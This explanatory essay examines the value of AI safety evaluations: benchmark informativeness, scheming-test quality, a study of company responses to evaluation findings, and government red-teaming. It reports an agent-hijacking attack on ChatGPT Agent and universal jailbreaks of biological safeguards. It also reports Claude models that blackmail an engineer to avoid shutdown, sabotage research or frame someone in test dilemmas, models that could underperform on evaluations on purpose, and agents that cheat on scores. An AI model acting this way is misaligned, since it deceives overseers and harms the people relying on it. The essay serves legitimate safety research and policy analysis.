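Easy benchmarks are common because many groups can write, run and publish them quickly, with little money and without asking a company for access. A hard test may need expert participants, secret data, unpublished software flaws or months of work, and it may stay useful for only a year or two. The number of tests can therefore keep growing while evaluators still have very few that could change a decision.

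Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could help someone build a weapon. If 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones would pass an easy quiz, a pass should raise the evaluator's estimate only to about 22%. If 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones would pass a laboratory-based test, a pass should raise the estimate from 20% to 80%, and a failure should lower it to 5%.

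Ten easy quizzes would not make up for the missing laboratory test. Passing all ten would raise the estimate to only about 39% even if their errors were completely independent, and quizzes on the same subject tend to share errors. Failing a quiz would be reassuring, so quizzes were useful while models still failed them, but they lost most of that value once models routinely passed.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the two sides can reach opposite conclusions about the same field. It looks oversupplied to someone counting benchmarks, but it may have nothing suitable for someone who has to decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

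A difficult test can also be badly designed. The British institute made this criticism of tests for scheming, comparing them with research from earlier decades that tried to teach apes language. Mayne's *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* summarises the institute's recommendations that researchers include proper control conditions, define the concept they are testing, and avoid exaggerating or relying on anecdotes. These are ordinary rules of science, and Mayne thinks the real disagreement is over how badly the scheming research breaks them. For example, a test that doesn't separate scheming from following instructions can't show how often a model would scheme in normal use.

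Mayne sees evaluations as a way to decide where to send scarce money and people. If a poor test exaggerates scheming, funders will put too much into preventing scheming and too little into other dangers. Some researchers reply that frightening demonstrations bring so much new money into AI safety that the distortion is worth it. Mayne suspects they are right in the short run, but shares Leicht's worry about credibility and expects exaggeration to make it harder to tell whether any mitigation works. On this view, adding poor tests could widen the gap that Apollo described.

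### Whether the gap can close

Apollo believed that more money, people and time would solve all the problems it listed. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were much less hopeful. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they listed what evaluators must assume before treating a model's poor test result as evidence that it is safe. Evaluators must assume that they have thought of every route to the harm, that the model can't do the dangerous task without first being able to do the test task, and that they have drawn out everything the model can do.

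Barnett and Thiergart think these assumptions may be defensible when the danger is a human criminal. Evaluators can work with experts to identify the routes a criminal would think of, and can give themselves better access than a criminal would have, such as a version of the model without safety training. But they know of no way to justify the assumptions when the danger is a model acting on its own, because it might find a route that no human has considered or do badly on the evaluation on purpose.

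Forecasting what future models will be able to do requires even more assumptions. Companies count on seeing precursor capabilities well before a model can carry out a whole attack, but nobody can reliably predict how long that interval will be, or whether there will be one. Evaluators could earn trust by making forecasts and checking them against later models, but there may not be many generations of models left before a dangerous one.

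If this is right, more and better tests could largely close the gap for biological weapons and hacking, but not for loss of control, where Cotra finds the methods least settled. Barnett and Thiergart would require companies to publish and defend their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the defence was inadequate. A strict version of this rule, like the burden of proof that Alfour wants, would probably amount to a ban for now.

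Readers of Apollo's essay raised a similar objection. They doubted that behavioural tests alone could show that no future method would bring out a given ability in a model. One reader thought that better tests would at best let experts say that a catastrophe seemed unlikely enough, given the results and the trends. The essay's defenders mostly conceded this. They wanted a forecast with a margin of error, such as a 95% upper limit on what an attacker with $1 million could get from the model within four years. Companies would add precautions if that limit crossed a threshold.

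Such forecasts are possible only if elicitation improves models predictably. Evaluators can extrapolate if better prompts and tools bring steady, shrinking gains, but not if a new technique occasionally makes a model ten times better. The British institute's logarithmic curve is encouraging because it shows that at least one way of getting more out of a model follows a regular pattern. But newer models gained more from extra computing than older ones did, so a curve for one model may be a poor guide to the next. Finding that elicitation is unpredictable would still be useful, because it would give companies a reason to leave larger safety margins.

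Some evaluators now rely less on tests of the model alone. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds analysis of incidents inside an AI company, whether its AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who actively try to make a model misbehave. Observing models in real use partly avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, since a model doing real work has less reason to suspect a test. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

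Cotra argues that outsiders should spend less effort on verifying companies' safety claims, which are mostly too vague to verify, and more on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the reasoning, and incompetent or overly friendly evaluators would be easier to spot. As a METR employee, Cotra also has an interest in more investigations. But the proposal calls for different recruits from those Apollo's essay would have brought in. It needs people who can reconstruct an incident from a company's internal records more than people who can write benchmarks.

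## Whether evaluation findings lead to safer models

Evaluations and mitigation research compete for people and money, but engineers can't tell whether a safeguard works until somebody tests it. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmless questions that measure knowledge relevant to chemical weapons. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests to see whether the models would help.

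OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70–75% of the harmless questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A knowledge test alone would have missed that difference. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests but answered only 45% of the questions correctly, so o1 would be more dangerous if somebody stole it or got past its safeguards. Testing only refusals would not have shown this. Bowen and colleagues used the harmless questions as a stand-in because they had no access to versions without safeguards. They want companies to publish results from before and after mitigation.

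The two kinds of work therefore depend on each other up to a point. The value of adding another evaluator depends largely on how often companies fix the problems evaluators find.

### What companies did about 179 serious findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to count how often evaluation findings lead to safer models. They collected 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

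Few of these were warnings that a particular company could act on. Casper and colleagues classed 211 of them, or 19%, as adverse. To count, a finding had to rest on evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. This is a sensible standard, because a company can't easily dismiss a hazard that its own policy describes.

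The study then looked for company responses to 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. It counted a response only if it was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the response publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the findings (86%).

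Under these criteria, a company counts as not responding if it retrained its model without saying so, or if it announced a new safeguard without mentioning the evaluator. The criteria are strict because, without that attribution, nobody outside the company could tell whether the test had caused the change. The 86% figure therefore measures how often public evidence of a response is missing. Casper and colleagues describe it this way too, and conclude that there is "limited public evidence" that companies respond consistently, in ways that outsiders can verify.

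Governments did little better. The Belfer study documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. This supports critics who say tests need binding rules behind them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also supports them, since it found that company frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or clear authority to decide. However, the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in the last month the Belfer study covers, so the study can't show what those powers will achieve.

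### Why silence is not proof of inaction

A company may have good reason to keep a repair quiet. If it describes a jailbreak it has just blocked, attackers can try variations on it. It may also fix many problems at once by changing how it trains its next model, which leaves no single finding to credit. Sometimes there is nothing to repair. If a test shows that a model knows a lot of virology, the right response may be a safeguard the company already has. A finding published in August 2026 was also at most three and a half months old when the study came out.

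Contracts can also stop evaluators from reporting a fix. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes its agreements with outside testers, which require written approval before testers publish and treat both their results and the contract terms as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved several. OpenAI can still announce a fix itself, but these terms make it hard for anyone else to do so.

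The study may also miss the findings most likely to lead to a fix. An evaluator who reports a flaw directly to a company's engineers may never publish it, so it wouldn't appear in a collection of published reports.

Still, companies like to publicize their repairs. On the same day in September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described publicly how government testers had helped improve their safeguards. A company that had fixed a simple, well-known flaw would probably want credit, so silence is at least weak evidence that it did not fix the flaw. The 25 documented responses may also slightly overstate what outside testing achieved, because a company's own staff might have found some of the same problems.

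The conclusion changes a great deal with the number of private fixes, as this table shows.

| Share of the 154 silent cases fixed privately | Findings that led to action | Share of all 179 | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 14% | 7.2 times |
| A quarter | about 64 | 35% | 2.8 times |
| Half | 102 | 57% | 1.8 times |

If companies fixed none of the cases they were silent about, only one significant finding in seven led to action. Getting companies to act on every significant finding would then increase the number of fixes sevenfold without any new tests. If companies privately fixed half of the silent cases, it would less than double the number of fixes.

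A donor could fund either more findings or work that makes companies respond more often, such as lobbying, follow-up tests or engineers to make the repairs. The field produced the 179 findings in three and a half years, or about 50 a year, so raising the response rate by ten percentage points would lead to about five more fixes a year. To get the same five fixes from testing alone, evaluators would need about 36 more significant findings a year if companies act on 14% of them, which would increase the field's output by roughly 70%. If companies act on 57%, evaluators would need only about nine more, an increase of about 18%.

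If companies did nothing in most of the silent cases, the next researcher should probably work on getting findings acted on. If they fixed the flaw privately in many of them, another skilled tester would be much more useful. This calculation treats every finding as equally serious and leaves out how much work it would take to raise the response rate by ten points, which nobody knows. It also doesn't show what kind of person could raise the rate. Mitigation researchers can help a company that wants to fix a flaw but doesn't know how, but a company that is unwilling to fix one needs a regulator or customer to insist.

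The true rate is probably above 14%, but there isn't enough evidence to say how far above. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Even a modest rule requiring companies to respond to each serious finding within a few months and let the evaluator test the repair would show which row of the table is most accurate.

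### Tests that led to a fix

The best-documented fixes come from government testers who worked directly with a company's engineers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws, but at first thought that other protections would prevent an attacker from using them.

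The CAISI team then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions take control of the agent. The combination worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where they were logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

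The British institute's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May 2025, its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which would get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse on many different requests. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off individual protections so that the testers could attack the others separately. The two teams met about once a week. When the testers broke a safeguard, OpenAI strengthened it and the testers tried again.

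The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its rules, and others to retrain its classifiers. One set of flaws had let malicious inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. By the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but these required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. According to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger.

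OpenAI wrote this account and had a strong incentive to select its successes. But the details are specific, and AISI says its specialists work with developers both to inform governments about risks and to strengthen the developers' safeguards, so this kind of red-teaming is both evaluation and mitigation.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave both institutes access to its systems at several stages of development. Anthropic also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the collaboration produced a classifier for nuclear misuse, which the company now runs on conversations with Claude. Early data suggested that the classifier worked well on real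 conversations, and Anthropic planned to share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic would have struggled to build this safeguard without the government's nuclear experts.

Outside reviewers can also improve a test without changing the model. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could do. This was too expensive for outsiders to repeat, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods over several weeks. It changed the final training process after their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This is close to the formal response Casper and colleagues want for every serious finding, though the reviewers' comments were about the quality of a risk estimate.

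These repairs took a lot of work on both sides. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Its engineers also built special configurations for the British testers. Evaluations can therefore take time from mitigation staff even when nobody changes jobs, although here much of that time went into the repairs.

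Most of these cases were security flaws or jailbreaks. A tester can demonstrate such a flaw, an engineer can fix it, and the tester can try the attack again. It is much less clear what an engineer should fix when a test finds that a model is good at biology or inclined to deceive. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, after the accidents of 2026. This was the largest recent response to misbehaviour, and critics can fairly point out that it was prompted by break-ins at other organisations rather than by a bad test score.

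### Training a model to pass the test

The obvious way to fix a bad tendency in a model is to train it on situations like those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to do this. The company's tests had found that Claude 4 models sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

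The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that resisted temptation. They expected this to work well, but the rate fell only to 15%. Responses that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting worked much better. The researchers then tried a third set of training data that was less like the test, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice.

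| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% or less |

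The models in the last two rows were not equally safe, although their results look equally good. Anthropic also has an automated audit, in which an AI system puts the model in many other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall result on an older version of the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

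Kutasov and colleagues call the direct approach risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Shevlane and colleagues warned about this in 2023, and Anthropic later measured it. With only the three original tests, Anthropic would have had little reason to prefer the better method, so the mitigation depended on a second measurement that nobody had trained the model to pass.

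The original tests also helped the researchers find the cause. They considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, and concluded that the problem came mainly from gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the tests the models acted as agents with tools. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the training conversations, the model's behaviour in the tests improved faster, even though it never needed to use the tools. They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. A large, well-constructed set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

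This is probably the clearest public case of an evaluation changing how a company trains its models, since these lessons shaped most of the changes to Anthropic's safety training data between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic ran the tests itself, so a study of outside findings would miss this case. The work did not fully solve the problem. Kutasov and colleagues warned that their tests could not rule out harmful behaviour in situations they hadn't covered, and the reckless hacking by Mythos 5 that came to light two months later seems to have happened in one of those situations.

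### When AI agents make the repairs

A company that can measure a failure well may not need many human researchers to reduce it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 were given ten failures to reduce in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), compliance with jailbreaks and leaking private information.

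Five agents worked on each failure at the same time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes training the model on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared what they learned. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The agents knew the names of three to five benchmarks for the failure but never saw the test questions. The researchers also kept back another benchmark and did not tell the agents about it.

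For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the gap closed across benchmarks, which gives little credit for doing well on only some of them. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

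For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the result on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the separate audits. But when the agents tried to improve the score on a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' result. Researchers, human or AI, can settle on a narrow fix when they rely on a narrow measure, and using several different measures makes this less likely.

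Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The agents' best method did better than the human ideas on all seven failures that those ideas covered. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, excluding the cost of graphics processors.

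The repairs made the models somewhat worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so it did not count as a failure on the check of general abilities. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the reported results came from those attempts.

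Small open models are very different from the systems that people worry about most, so Chen and colleagues also tried a harder case. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, it scored 65% in an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the model's score on this kind of audit, so the 65% may overstate how well the method works.

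These results change the relative value of evaluators and mitigation researchers. If an AI agent can reduce a measurable failure in two days for a modest sum, another person doing the same work adds less than before. Somebody still has to write the benchmarks, check that they measure the right thing and keep some of them secret. The agents needed at least 30 benchmarks for ten failures, in addition to the hidden ones. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to aim for when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has written a test for it. The first good test for such a failure could now be worth much more than it was in 2023, though another sycophancy benchmark probably would not be.

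By the same reasoning, bad tests become more harmful, because agents will quickly find ways to do well on them. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which AI agents did alignment research. The scores the agents tried to raise often failed to capture the purpose of the task, and the agents sometimes cheated brazenly. Each project produced a couple of hundred sets of proposed changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read them often misunderstood what had happened.

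*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that companies could automate alignment research step by step, relying on a safety case for each new generation of agents, and end up convinced that a badly misaligned model is safe. This could happen even if no agent deliberately sabotaged the work. The danger is greatest where people can't reliably judge the answer, whereas Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks. Human mitigation researchers therefore still have plenty to do on problems that nobody knows how to score, such as supervising a model more capable than its supervisors.

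### Evaluators who now build safeguards

Some of the best-known evaluators have also moved into mitigation. The British institute runs its own tests and funds alignment research through its Alignment Project. The grants it can award to outside researchers, mostly for work other than evaluations, equal more than a fifth of its yearly budget, although the awards may be spread over more than one year.

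Apollo has developed a product that monitors AI agents for signs of scheming. This follows naturally from its three years of trying to provoke deception in a laboratory. It already has records of models misbehaving, which it can use to train a monitor, and it knows how easily a badly designed test can produce a false alarm. Apollo also worked with OpenAI on the study of training against covert actions, where its job was to find out whether a mitigation worked.

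These moves count against the idea that evaluations work permanently draws people away from reducing risk. A researcher who tests models for deception can learn what it looks like and then build something to stop it, and a government institute can use its reputation for testing to raise money for alignment. If this happens often, some of the people who went into evaluations in 2023 were in effect training for mitigation work.

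A critic could argue that evaluators may be turning to safeguards because they have noticed that another test adds little, or because a monitoring product brings in money that tests don't. There is some truth in this, but it would also mean that the field is correcting itself without a campaign to persuade anyone to leave. Two organisations are too few to settle the matter, and nobody seems to have counted how many individual evaluators have moved to safeguards, or how many mitigation researchers have moved to evaluations, as Greenblatt did when he joined METR.

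Testing models while also helping to fix them creates a conflict of interest too. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI examines whether the company would notice a model working against it. If it would not, the company might want to buy a monitor, which Apollo sells. Apollo could reduce this problem by letting another evaluator test its monitor and by not selling it to companies it is assessing. The British institute has a milder version of the problem, because it may later have to judge safeguards that it helped to design. In both cases the practical solution is for someone else to test the fix, which requires more evaluators but not necessarily more benchmarks.
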